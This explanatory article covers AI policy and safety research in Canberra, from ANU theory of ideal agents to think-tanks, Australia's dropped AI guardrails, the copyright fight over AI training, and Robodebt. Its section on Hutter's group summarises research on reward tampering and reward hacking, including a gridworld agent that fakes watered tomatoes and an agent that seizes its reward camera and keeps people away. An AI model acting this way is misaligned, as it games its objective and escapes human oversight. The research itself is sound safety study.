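# AI policy and AI safety in Canberra and the Australian Capital Territory

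## Canberra's two governments and its research groups

Canberra is the capital of Australia and the seat of two governments. The federal government makes law for the whole country and runs most of its departments from the city. The government of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), the self-governing territory that contains Canberra, runs local services such as schools and hospitals. Both make AI policy, though on very different scales. The city also has several think-tanks that work close to the departments they advise, and the Australian National University (ANU), where a small group was studying the mathematics of misbehaving AI agents years before Australia had an AI policy. The federal government's AI Safety Institute and campaigners such as the charity Good Ancestors arrived more recently.

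Until 1989 the federal government administered the territory. A federal act of 1988 then gave it an elected Legislative Assembly, which now has 25 members and chooses a Chief Minister. The Assembly legislates on most of the matters an Australian state would handle, as well as those of a city council, but its laws have effect only so far as they are consistent with federal law. In 2013 the High Court struck down the ACT's same-sex marriage act because it conflicted with federal marriage law. The ACT government can set rules for how its own teachers, nurses and officials use chatbots, but it has no authority over federal departments in Canberra, and only the federal Parliament can impose duties on AI companies nationwide.

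Several federal bodies share the work on AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR) led on AI policy from 2023 to mid-2026. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) sets rules for how federal agencies use technology, including AI. The Attorney-General's Department is responsible for privacy and copyright law, and therefore for the question of whose data and books developers may use to train AI. Parliamentary committees hold public inquiries, question officials and companies, and make non-binding recommendations to the government.

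### Marcus Hutter and the mathematics of ideal agents

Canberra's oldest work on AI safety grew out of a definition. In 2000, before he came to Australia, the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a formal model of a perfectly intelligent agent, which he named AIXI. He joined the ANU in 2006 and built a group around the theory. An agent in this sense is anything that acts, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. At step *k* AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

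$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each *q* is a program that might be generating the agent's world, taking the actions *a* as input and producing observations *o* and rewards *r*. The last sum covers every program whose output matches the history so far and the future under consideration. It weights each program by 2 to the power of −ℓ(*q*), where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs, which represent simpler explanations, count for more. The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step *m*. The sums that alternate with maxima average over what the world might do, and the maxima select the agent's best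 action at each later step.

Suppose that only two programs fit the evidence, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which AIXI rescales to probabilities of 80% and 20%. The agent must choose between two buttons. The left button gives a reward of 1 if the first program is correct, and the right button gives a reward of 5 if the second is correct. Otherwise, they give nothing. The average reward is 0.8 for the left button and 1.0 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button even though the second program is less probable. If no reward comes, the second program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum.

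Nobody can build AIXI, because it is incomputable, which Hutter called the model's major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The last sum requires knowing which of infinitely many programs would ever produce the observed history, and since some programs run forever, no general procedure can determine this. As Bill Hibbard described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), running more programs for longer raises the estimated weights toward their true values, but one never learns how large the remaining error is. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called AIXI "limit-computable", which means that some procedure's guesses would eventually settle on the right answer, though there would be no way to tell when they had. But in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Hutter and his doctoral student Jan Leike proved that AIXI is not limit-computable,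 although a version allowed to fall slightly short of the best achievable reward is.

A second paper by Leike and Hutter that year, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, raised a more serious problem for AIXI. The weights depend on how long each program is, and that depends on the choice of *U*. On another machine the two programs above might take 7 and 5 bits, which would change their weights from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%. The choice matters little for pure prediction in the long run, because enough data will outweigh it, but an agent's own actions affect what data it gets. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that puts most of the weight on a world in which any departure from some fixed routine, such as doing nothing, brings zero reward forever after. On that machine, AIXI keeps to the routine as long as it brings a little reward, so it never collects the evidence that would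 correct its expectation.

They also proved that every policy is "Pareto optimal" across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. A year earlier, Hibbard had reported Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal as a point in AIXI's favour. Hutter's proof is still correct, but an agent that acts at random is also Pareto optimal.

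The group's safety work began from another feature of the model. AIXI maximises only its reward signal, which raises the question of what an agent would do if it could interfere with that signal. Tom Everitt, another of Hutter's doctoral students, studied this with Hutter and three DeepMind researchers in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). They considered agents whose reward readings are sometimes wrong because of a faulty sensor, a bug or the agent's own interference. An agent that has only the readings cannot tell a very good state from one where the sensor sticks at the maximum, and they proved that without further assumptions no learning method can be relied on to do well. They found two partial remedies. The first is to give the agent other evidence about what is valuable, so that readings can be checked against each other. The second is to have it choose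 at random among fairly good options, since the highest reading is the most likely to be false.

Everitt, Hutter and others later proposed a different design, in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by rewriting that function. Depending on how it plans, however, it may also have an incentive to stop its designers from rewriting the function. Leike, by then at DeepMind, tested the simpler problem in small simulated worlds with Everitt and others in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). In one of them, an agent earned reward for every tomato that looked watered. Standard learning algorithms found that the agent earned more reward by standing on a square with a bucket, which made all the tomatoes look watered, than by watering them.

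Michael Cohen, who had worked with Hutter at the ANU before moving to Oxford, reached the most alarming conclusion. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), he, Hutter and Michael Osborne imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, with a camera that passes the number to an agent. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: reward depends on the state of the world, or reward depends on what the camera sees. A good enough learner would think of both and run a simple test, such as putting a piece of paper with a high number in front of the lens. The result would support the second hypothesis. The agent's best plan would then be to control the camera and keep people away from it permanently, using whatever resources help.

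Each step is an assumption that one can reject, and the paper lists it as one. The researcher Alexander Turner disputed the premise in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), arguing that training with rewards shapes a system's habits without necessarily making reward its goal. If he is right about the systems companies build, the argument covers fewer of them than it appears to, but his objection does not invalidate it for an agent that does plan to maximise reward.

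By the time Australian ministers began to ask about advanced AI, most of the people the ANU had trained to think about it were in London and California. Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he co-led the team working on how to control superhuman AI, and then to Anthropic in 2024. Everitt joined DeepMind, and Cohen went from Oxford to Berkeley. Hutter himself joined DeepMind in 2019 but kept an honorary professorship at the ANU. (Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was also Hutter's student, but in Switzerland.)

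### Cybernetics at the ANU

Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist, returned to Australia in 2017 after nearly two decades at Intel and founded the 3A Institute at the ANU in partnership with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The three As are autonomy, agency and assurance, and each stands for a question to ask about any system that senses and acts in the world. For a driverless bus, the questions are how far it can act without instructions, what limits people have put on its freedom to do so, and how anyone can be confident that it is safe. Bell and her colleagues later added questions about how people and the system interact, how to measure whether it is working well, and what its builders intended. Engineers would recognise most of these questions, but the institute made a habit of asking them about the whole arrangement, including the passengers and road rules as well as the software.

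It put much of its effort into teaching. From 2019 it ran a master's degree in applied cybernetics. Cybernetics, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, is the study of feedback and control in machines, organisms and organisations. Students from quite different professions learned to build small systems together and analyse them critically. This work was quite different from AI safety in Hutter's sense and produced no theorems, but it trained people to make the kind of judgements public servants must make when buying AI systems.

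The institute became part of a new ANU School of Cybernetics in 2021. Bell became the university's vice-chancellor in January 2024 and soon began a cost-cutting programme, Renew ANU, which also affected her old school. ANU's *VC's staff update* set out a plan for the College of Engineering, Computing and Cybernetics to take in mathematics and environmental studies and become the College of Systems and Society, the name it now uses. Bell resigned as vice-chancellor in September 2025 after a long dispute over the cuts. The Australian National Audit Office later found that the university's council had approved the $250 million restructure without clear evidence that it was necessary or achievable, according to Campus Review's *Insufficient evidence for Renew ANU, audit finds*. ANU now promises in its *FAQs* on the programme that the remaining plans will not abolish any occupied post.

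It is hard to judge how the school has fared. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, an article in the student newspaper Woroni, counted 28 academic staff and only 15 doctoral students, and presented the school as favoured. The university asked for a retraction. In January 2026 the editors kept the article but apologised for leaving out context on staffing and scholarships. At the request of staff in the college, they also added that the school, like many others, had taken substantial budget cuts. The headcount may well be right, but it is weak evidence of favouritism because a school that mainly teaches a master's degree will have few doctoral students anyway.

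### Seth Lazar on algorithmic power

The philosopher Seth Lazar led the ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project from 2018 to 2021. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists to work on the morality, law and politics of data and AI. Its early work included a 2021 paper by Lazar and Claire Benn, listed in his *Researcher Profile*, on "automated influence", the use of personal data to target messages that change what people do. Critics usually object that each such message invades privacy or manipulates someone. Benn and Lazar thought this objection was weak when applied to one advertisement and one person, but much stronger when applied to a whole society in which a few firms can do this to everybody.

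Lazar then asked when such power can be justified. In *Automatic Authorities*, which sets out his argument most directly, one party has power over another when it can significantly shape the other's life by changing their options or what they know and want. Automated systems give a great deal of this power to whoever runs them, because they determine which posts people see, who gets a loan or a benefit, and which sellers a buyer hears about. Such power is not always bad, but it puts at risk individual freedom, people's standing as equals, and a community's ability to govern itself. Lazar infers that anyone who holds it has to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the right party to hold it.

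The second and third tests, how power is used and who uses it, matter most. A social media company that retunes its feed to suppress harassment, and succeeds, has used its power for a good end. But it fails the second test if it changed the rules overnight, will not explain them and hears no appeals, and it fails the third if nobody authorised it to set the terms of public debate for a whole country. The good outcome doesn't make up for either failure. Lazar also concludes from this that those who govern through opaque software owe the public, and not only the person affected, enough explanation to check that they are using their power properly.

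The obvious objection that users agreed to all this and can leave, like members of a club that sets its rules without an election, fails where leaving means losing touch with everyone who stays. It also does nothing for people who never joined but live with the effects on elections or the news. The "who" test has a worse problem. If a private company is the wrong party to govern speech, the readiest alternative is the state, and many people who accept the argument up to that point would prefer an unaccountable feed to one tuned by a government ministry. The argument shows convincingly that something is missing from private algorithmic government, but it is less help in choosing a replacement.

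Lazar has since turned to AI safety more directly. His Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory (MINT) Lab studies how well language models reason about morality and how to govern AI agents. An ANU philosophy notice, *Thursday Seminar, June 11th* (2026), announced his talk on experiments to measure and improve how models recognise moral reasons and act on them. This work is also leaving Canberra. Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* lists his ANU professorship as ending in 2026 and a new one at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. The university already presents the lab as his research group there, and expects Oxford University Press to publish his book *The Algorithmic City* this year.

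### The Tech Policy Design Centre

Johanna Weaver was Australia's lead negotiator on cyber matters at the United Nations until June 2021. Later that year she became the first director of the ANU's Tech Policy Design Centre. She told InnovationAus, in *Former diplomat to head ANU tech policy centre*, that Australians talked too much about which states might be hacking them and too little about technology's other effects on the country. The centre's method was co-design, in which officials, companies, community groups and academics would draft policy together instead of commenting on a nearly finished government draft.

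It applied the method to how government works before applying it to any particular technology. It made a kit for designing technology policy with the Tech Council of Australia, the industry's lobby group. In ANU Reporter's *New kit to deliver better tech policy*, the head of the government's Digital Technology Taskforce welcomed the kit. It also produced a report that recommended a specialist cabinet committee on technology, advised by a panel of independent experts. ANU Reporter's *Major report calls for new tech regulation model* quotes Weaver commending it to "any incoming government". Regulators and departments were each dealing with only part of what the same companies did, and the committee would have given one group of ministers a view of the whole. An evident weakness of co-design is that the companies facing regulation have the most staff to send to the meetings.

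In February 2024 the university made the centre permanent, and ANU (2024) announced a new curriculum and an advisory board, but the permanent status lasted less than a year. In January 2025 Weaver, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Sunita Kumar launched an independent non-profit in Canberra, the Tech Policy Design Institute, to carry on the work. ACS's *Government and tech leaders back new think tank* described the institute as a spin-out after three years of incubation, while Startup Daily's *Atlassian and government back tech policy think tank after ANU cans it* (2025) presented it as a project that ANU had axed. The founding contributors included DISR, the Department of Finance, Apple, Amazon, Atlassian and the Australian Computer Society (ACS). The institute therefore started with money from the department then in charge of AI policy and from firms with a large stake in that policy. This doesn't prove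 that its advice favours them, but readers of its work on AI regulation should know about the funding. In July 2025 Weaver was using the institute to promote an essay on an Australian-led "new deal" for technology, under neither American nor Chinese control, which she discussed on Burning Platforms' *Digital New Deal with Johanna Weaver* (2025).

### ASPI and the counting of Chinese research

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) is older than any of these groups. The federal government founded it in 2001 to give ministers defence advice from outside the Department of Defence, and still owns it as a company with its own council. It had 66 staff in June 2025, 50 of them in Canberra. Its best-known work on AI is the Critical Technology Tracker, which it launched in March 2023 to compare countries' research in fields of military or economic importance.

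To compile the tracker, ASPI's analysts search a large database of journal and conference publications for each technology and keep the most cited 10% from each year. They divide the credit for each paper among its authors and their employers. In an example from ASPI (2024), each author of a five-author paper gets a fifth of the credit, and if one of them has two employers, each employer gets a tenth. The analysts add up these fractions over five years to calculate each country's share. ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The risk is high if the leading country has at least three times the output of the runner-up and at least eight of the world's top ten institutions. If the leader has three and a half times the output but only four of the top ten institutions, the risk is still rated low, because the leader has to meet both conditions.

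China is far ahead on this measure. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), published on ASPI's own website, reports that China led in 66 of 74 technologies in December 2025. ASPI's analysts rated generative AI and computer vision, both new to the list, as high monopoly risks. In the March 2026 update, The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), China leads in 69, having taken three from the United States, including natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. The number of AI technologies rated high-risk doubled to four, including advanced data analytics and machine learning. Only three Australian universities reached a global top ten in any of the 74 fields, and the ANU was not one of them.

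ASPI describes this as a measure of research effort, which points to a country's future strength rather than its current ability. The tracker has ranked China first in aircraft-engine research since 2023, but China's new airliner, the C919, uses engines from a French-American company. Wang Yanbo of the University of Hong Kong suggested in *Nature*'s *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* that the choice of technologies also matters, since China has focused on new fields and is weaker in established ones such as chips.

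Citations are also an imperfect measure of research strength. Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay found in *Paper Tiger?* that Chinese scientists cite their compatriots more than the size of the country would predict, and by a wider margin than scientists of any other major country. Correcting for this moved China down to fourth in their overall ranking. American and Chinese researchers also sometimes work on different topics, and sometimes work together. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that American work stood out in basic advances in deep learning and Chinese work in computer vision and its uses in surveillance and industry. In 2019, 24% of each country's highly cited AI papers were joint work with the other. Citation counts also miss the methods that companies keep secret, which is a serious gap when assessing the most capable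 AI models. The tracker is decent evidence that China has a very large and improving body of AI researchers, but weak evidence of who has the best model.

On the day of the December 2025 update, ASPI also published a report that accused the Chinese Communist Party of using language models to automate censorship, as Asia Times reported. Such research has brought ASPI attention abroad and criticism at home from people who consider it partisan on China. That dispute has also come to involve ASPI's funding. According to ASPI (2025), the Department of Defence gave it $4 million in core funding in the 2023–24 financial year, 32.8% of its revenue, and other federal agencies supplied another 28.8%. Foreign governments provided 14.1%. Arms companies such as Thales and Northrop Grumman also contribute, though the defence industry's total for 2024–25 was under $400,000.

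In 2024 Peter Varghese, a former head of the foreign affairs department, reviewed federal funding for strategic policy research. He recommended that ASPI compete for its money from 2027, that a Defence official observe its council, and that the government stop paying for its Washington office. The government agreed to stop funding the office. In ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) the chair and executive director admitted to "some funding challenges" but took the review as confirming that independent think-tanks are essential.

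The competition opened in September 2026. The *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program* offers the entire sector $58.3 million over five years, or a little under $12 million a year. ASPI's old core grant would be about a third of that annual sum. To qualify, an organisation must devote most of its work to research priorities that a committee of senior national security officials sets each year. The Minister for Defence picks the winners, and Defence approves their annual plans. ASPI fits those terms well, but a group that worked mainly on the safety of civilian AI would not. Guests on the international relations scholar Darren Lim's podcast discussed whether a government can ask think-tanks to contest its policies more while also directing more of what they study, in *What are think tanks for?*, an episode recorded a month after applications closed. Competition answers an old complaint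 that ASPI held a privileged place, but it leaves ASPI and any other winners dependent on the goodwill of the minister whose policies they are supposed to test.

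## Mandatory guardrails proposed and dropped, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, DISR asked the public whether Australia's laws were adequate for AI. Its discussion paper on "safe and responsible AI" received 448 public responses, many about copyright, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog. The department began to consider regulating AI uses according to their risk, as the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill proposed.

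The government's interim response, in January 2024, concluded that existing laws probably did too little to prevent harm from AI. Discrimination, negligence and misleading conduct were already illegal whether or not software was involved, but most of these laws are enforced only after somebody has been hurt and complains. The government therefore promised to consult on mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses and to leave low-risk uses largely alone. It also appointed a temporary group of experts to help design the safeguards. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) lists the law professors Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson among the group's members.

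### The September 2024 proposals

Ed Husic, then the industry minister, launched the resulting proposals paper in September 2024, as Abbott (2024) reported in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*. Under its ten guardrails, developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, including a plan for complying with the law;
2. run a risk-management process;
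3. protect the system and control the quality and origin of its data;
4. test the system before use and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee it and step in;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates what they see;
7. give affected people a way to challenge its use or its results;
8. share information about data, models and risks with other companies in the supply chain;
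9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. assess the system against the guardrails and certify that it complies.

A use of AI could count as high-risk because of its possible effects on a person's human rights, health, safety or legal position, on groups and their collective rights, or on the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. The classification also depended on how severe and widespread those effects would be. DISR preferred these principles to a fixed list of uses, which would be clearer but would soon be outdated.

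A test based on use does not suit general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because the same model can suggest a recipe or rank job applicants, and its developer cannot foresee everything customers will do with it. DISR therefore proposed to apply guardrails to the most advanced of these models whatever their use, which left the problem of defining which models those were. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* asked for more clarity and quoted a passage in which DISR explained general-purpose "models" as a kind of "AI systems". The difference between models and systems matters in such a law because one company usually trains the model and others build systems on it, and each needs to know its duties.

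The paper set out three ways to legislate. Parliament could write the guardrails into existing laws sector by sector, which would use regulators' expertise but could leave gaps between sectors. A framework act could define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, and existing regulators would enforce them under their own amended laws. Or Parliament could pass a single AI act for the whole economy. Only the third option would clearly have covered developers of general-purpose models, who have no sector regulator, but it carried the greatest risk of duplicating other laws.

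Consultation lasted four weeks. The government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis (2024), in *Taking responsibility*.

### A tool that screens job applicants

Suppose an employer uses software that scores CVs. A vendor built it on another company's language model and tuned it on the employer's past hiring decisions, from which it learned to favour recent degrees. Of 400 applicants, half are over 50. The software shortlists 20 of the older applicants (10%) and 60 of the younger ones (30%).

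The shortlisting software would almost certainly have counted as high-risk, since it affects people's right to equal treatment and their livelihoods at every vacancy. The vendor would have had to test and certify the software, and a competent test would have compared the two shortlisting rates. The company behind the language model would have had to tell the vendor about the model's known weaknesses. The employer would have had to monitor the results, give somebody the power to overrule them, tell applicants about the software and offer them a way to challenge a rejection.

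Existing law forbids much of what went wrong. The federal Age Discrimination Act bars employers from imposing unreasonable conditions that disadvantage older people, and the employer must prove that a condition is reasonable. But a rejected applicant of 55 receives only an email, and is unlikely ever to see the two percentages. She has to suspect the software before she can complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission and then go to court.

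Privacy law will help a job applicant a little. In its reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) explained that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they substantially automate and what personal information they use. The applicant could learn that an employer automates its shortlisting, but not what score she got or why. The government is still considering a right to ask for a meaningful explanation. In a government reply on AI at work, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations used "employees" to include job applicants where applicable, but left their rights to the definitions in each law.

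However, prevention does not always require an AI act. Since 2022, federal law has required employers to take reasonable steps to eliminate sex discrimination at work, so an employer whose software rejected women could breach that duty before anyone complained. Parliament could extend the duty to age or race discrimination, but this would still not require vendors to test their software.

### From voluntary standard to guidance

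The government released a Voluntary AI Safety Standard on 5 September 2024, the same day as the proposals paper. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation* describes the two as closely aligned. The first nine guardrails were much the same in both. In place of certification, the tenth proposed guardrail, the standard included consultation with the people an organisation's systems would affect. Much of the reason to adopt the standard was that a business following it would have met most of the planned law's requirements.

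The National AI Centre (NAIC), which promotes the use of AI in business, worked on the standard. It started inside the science agency CSIRO and moved in July 2024 to DISR, the department that was designing AI rules for companies. The move made it easier to keep the centre's advice to companies consistent with government policy, but it also tied that advice to a policy that soon changed.

In October 2025 the NAIC replaced the standard with its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand the impacts, manage the risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep human control. It has a short version for beginners and a longer one for technical staff and larger organisations. The government also offered a million free places in an online course based on it. For a small firm, six practices and a template policy are probably more useful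 than ten guardrails written with legislation in mind. But nobody checks whether firms follow the practices, and the vendor in the example could skip the test without breaking any rule.

### Parliament's inquiries

The Senate had set up an inquiry, the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, in March 2024. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) made 13 recommendations. The first was for dedicated legislation covering the whole economy, the third of DISR's options. The committee wanted principles to define high-risk uses, with a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models. It wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work, and work safety law to cover workplace risks from AI. Other recommendations called for more support for Australian AI, better planning of data centres, a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and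 a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. Three recommendations concerned creative workers, and the committee described technology companies' taking of their work as "unprecedented theft".

The committee's two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. (The Coalition is the main conservative opposition to the governing Labor Party.) Their *Dissenting report* called the governance of AI one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but held that any framework should protect security, intellectual property and democratic institutions without getting in the way of AI's opportunities. They commented on all 13 recommendations and proposed no alternatives. The independent senator David Pocock added his own comments, citing evidence from Greg Sadler, the head of Good Ancestors.

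The Australian Government took 16 months to answer the Senate committee, though governments are supposed to reply within three. Its reply of April 2026 dealt with the recommendations by theme instead of accepting or rejecting each. The government effectively rejected the first three, saying that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, with help from a new AI Safety Institute that would not be a regulator. It also played down the danger to jobs, citing a finding by Jobs and Skills Australia, a federal agency, that only 4% of the workforce was in occupations highly exposed to automation. The agency had assumed the abilities of GPT-4, a model released in 2023, so its finding was weak evidence about jobs in 2026.

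A House of Representatives committee studied generative AI in education and made 25 recommendations in September 2024. They broadly favoured using the technology in schools and universities, with protections for students and their data. The states and territories, which run the schools, had already agreed on a national framework for generative AI in schools in 2023. The federal government put $5 million into trials such as NSWEduChat, a chatbot built by the New South Wales education department.

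### Why the government retreated

Husic lost his ministry after the May 2025 election, and Tim Ayres took over the portfolio. In an interim report that August, the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, urged ministers to pause the mandatory guardrails until they had reviewed existing laws for gaps. It thought AI might add more than $116 billion to the economy over a decade and that badly designed regulation could threaten that gain. It argued that most harms from AI are familiar ones carried out with new technology, and that laws not tied to any particular technology can already cover them. If there was a gap, the Commission said, the government should first try to fix the existing law, then consider a new rule that applies to all technologies, and write rules for AI alone only as a last resort.

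Husic, now on the backbench, publicly called for an AI act, against his own government's direction. Much of the legal opinion gathered in 2024 supported his position. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) warned that current law might not adequately remedy some of the harms. Thirteen academics (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) went further in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, arguing that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose, and noting that the government agreed.

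The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the guardrails and relied on what the Department of Industry, Science and Resources called "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks" in *Keep Australians safe*. The plan lists separate reviews of consumer, health, medical-device, privacy and copyright law. The consumer law review had found that buyers of AI products have the same protections as other buyers, with only minor points to clarify. Regulators are to report any further gaps to the AI Safety Institute, and the government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. In effect, the review that the Commission had wanted before any decision on guardrails became a permanent process.

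Foreign precedents for an Australian AI act had also weakened. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and in November the European Commission proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk systems. As a small country that imports most of its AI, Australia had some reason not to go first.

The Commission's argument works well for the CV software, where the law needs better evidence, and perhaps a duty to test, more than a new concept of wrongdoing. It works badly for general-purpose models. If a model can help a novice attack a power grid, the law can punish the attacker, but no consumer or privacy regulator is responsible for making the developer check for that ability before release. The plan gave the job of checking for such abilities to an institute that had no power to compel anyone. In July 2026 the government changed course again and promised binding Australian Standards for AI.

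### Copyright and AI training

Copyright law, by contrast, was already strict, and the pressure was to loosen it. To train a model, a developer copies enormous numbers of texts, songs and images. In Australia this generally requires the owners' permission, because there is no general "fair use" defence like that of the United States, only exceptions for listed purposes such as research and criticism. In December 2023 the then Attorney-General set up a Copyright and AI Reference Group of creators, media and technology companies to discuss the issue, according to Bird & Bird's *3 Key Takeaways from Australia's Latest AI Copyright Law Reform Announcement*.

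In its August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission suggested a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. It would have let developers copy lawfully obtained material for training without permission or payment. Musicians and writers objected strongly, and the government ruled the exception out on 26 October. The Commission also backed away from the idea in December. According to Simpsons' *Productivity Commission recommends Australian Government wait and monitor*, the Commission now thought an exception was "too soon", partly because it was unclear how far a licensing market would develop.

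The Attorney-General's Department asked the reference group to consider licensing, the copyright status of work made with AI, and a cheaper way to bring small claims. Licensing proved the hardest. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* lists voluntary, collective and statutory licensing as the models under consideration. Under voluntary licensing, a developer must ask a songwriter for permission, and she can refuse or name a price. Under an extended form of collective licensing, a society that represents other songwriters can license her work even if she belongs to no organisation, though she can usually opt out. Under a statutory licence, the developer can use the song without her permission, and she receives a fee that she doesn't set.

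In July 2026 creators took an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures to Parliament House (AdNews, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations*, 2026). Later that month Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised them nearly everything they wanted. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, he said that no company should train AI on Australian work without the artist's control, including control of the price, and called anything less "theft".

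Two months later Senator Pocock tabled leaked consultation documents that were hard to reconcile with this. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. In one, a developer that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any other Australian material that its owners had not "digitally" protected. In the other, developers would sign with collecting societies, whose licences would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under both, creators who wanted to stay out would have to protect their work themselves. The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called it a text-and-data-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". This was a little unfair, since developers would have had to pay somebody, but it was close to the truth for unaffiliated songwriters, who could control the use of their work only if they knew to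 act first and would have no say over the price.

Rights-holders abroad also objected. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) warned that the proposals would breach Australia's treaty obligations and destroy the market for voluntary licences. News/Media Alliance (2026) published a letter to Albanese that also described this market as fast-developing. But APRA AMCOS, which licenses music in Australia, said that no major AI platform had sought a licence there in four years. If that is right, the Australian market can't have developed far.

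AI companies argue that strict copyright rules keep training, and the investment that comes with it, out of Australia without getting artists paid. Copyright law generally applies where the copying takes place, so a developer that trains its model in the United States needs no Australian licence for that copying and can still sell the model in Australia. Ayres called the situation a "stalemate" and wanted to "unlock AI training in Australia". OpenAI's Ann O'Leary reportedly said in September 2026 that the company was not ready to discuss training in Australia until the copyright barriers were resolved. Dean Ormston, the head of APRA AMCOS, replied that investment conditional on rewriting a country's property law "is not investment".

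The companies are right about the geography, and it is the best argument for some compromise. But it does not show how much training a looser law would attract, and O'Leary was a party to the negotiation when he made his remark. Companies are also investing in data centres without a change in the law. That same month, Anthropic reportedly agreed to lease part of a planned $32 billion complex in Queensland, where it is expected to run its models but, under current law, not train them.

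On 24 November 2026 Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the government make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid by companies that train large language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that do not comply. The Coalition supported the change, but the music industry still opposed any change to the law, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). Bansal (2026) observed in *AI is learning from creators' work* that the committee wanted both stronger copyright and more AI investment, and did not explain how payment would work. If the scheme covers only training in Australia, it will pay nothing for models trained elsewhere, which include nearly all the models Australians now use.

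Four days before the committee reported, the firm Shine Lawyers had begun investigating a class action against developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Bansal points out that the two efforts conflict, since a payment scheme would let developers train by paying, whereas the plaintiffs would argue that developers needed consent. She expects the government's draft legislation in early 2027.

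## How federal, ACT and defence bodies govern their own use of AI

Governments also use AI, and they can do more harm with it than most companies because they decide who gets a pension, a visa or a debt notice. Much of the Australian debate about this goes back to Robodebt, a welfare debt recovery scheme that did not use AI.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was a federal programme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to Austaxpolicy, it matched old benefit records with tax returns and largely replaced human investigation of discrepancies with a simple calculation. Australian benefits depend on a person's income each fortnight, but tax records gave income for much longer periods. If somebody could not produce old payslips, the software spread the income evenly over the whole period.

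For example, a person might earn $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when they draw benefits. Averaging their annual income of $26,000 assigns $1,000 to every fortnight. If the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200, the person is entitled to the full $600 while out of work, but only $200 on the averaged figures. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of $400 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and produces a debt of $5,200, although the person owes nothing.

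Averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings never vary, and this is least safe to assume about welfare recipients. According to ANU Reporter, Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor at the ANU, found in the government's own data that almost none of the recipients with earnings had a completely stable income from work. Governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage recipients to take casual and part-time work. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, when he thought officials "can't possibly have done that".

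The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017. The scheme continued for almost three more years. According to the commission, ministers announced in November 2019 that they would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, and in 2020 they reduced all the averaged debts to zero. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) shows about 220,000 reviews of recipients before early 2017 and about 930,000 afterwards.

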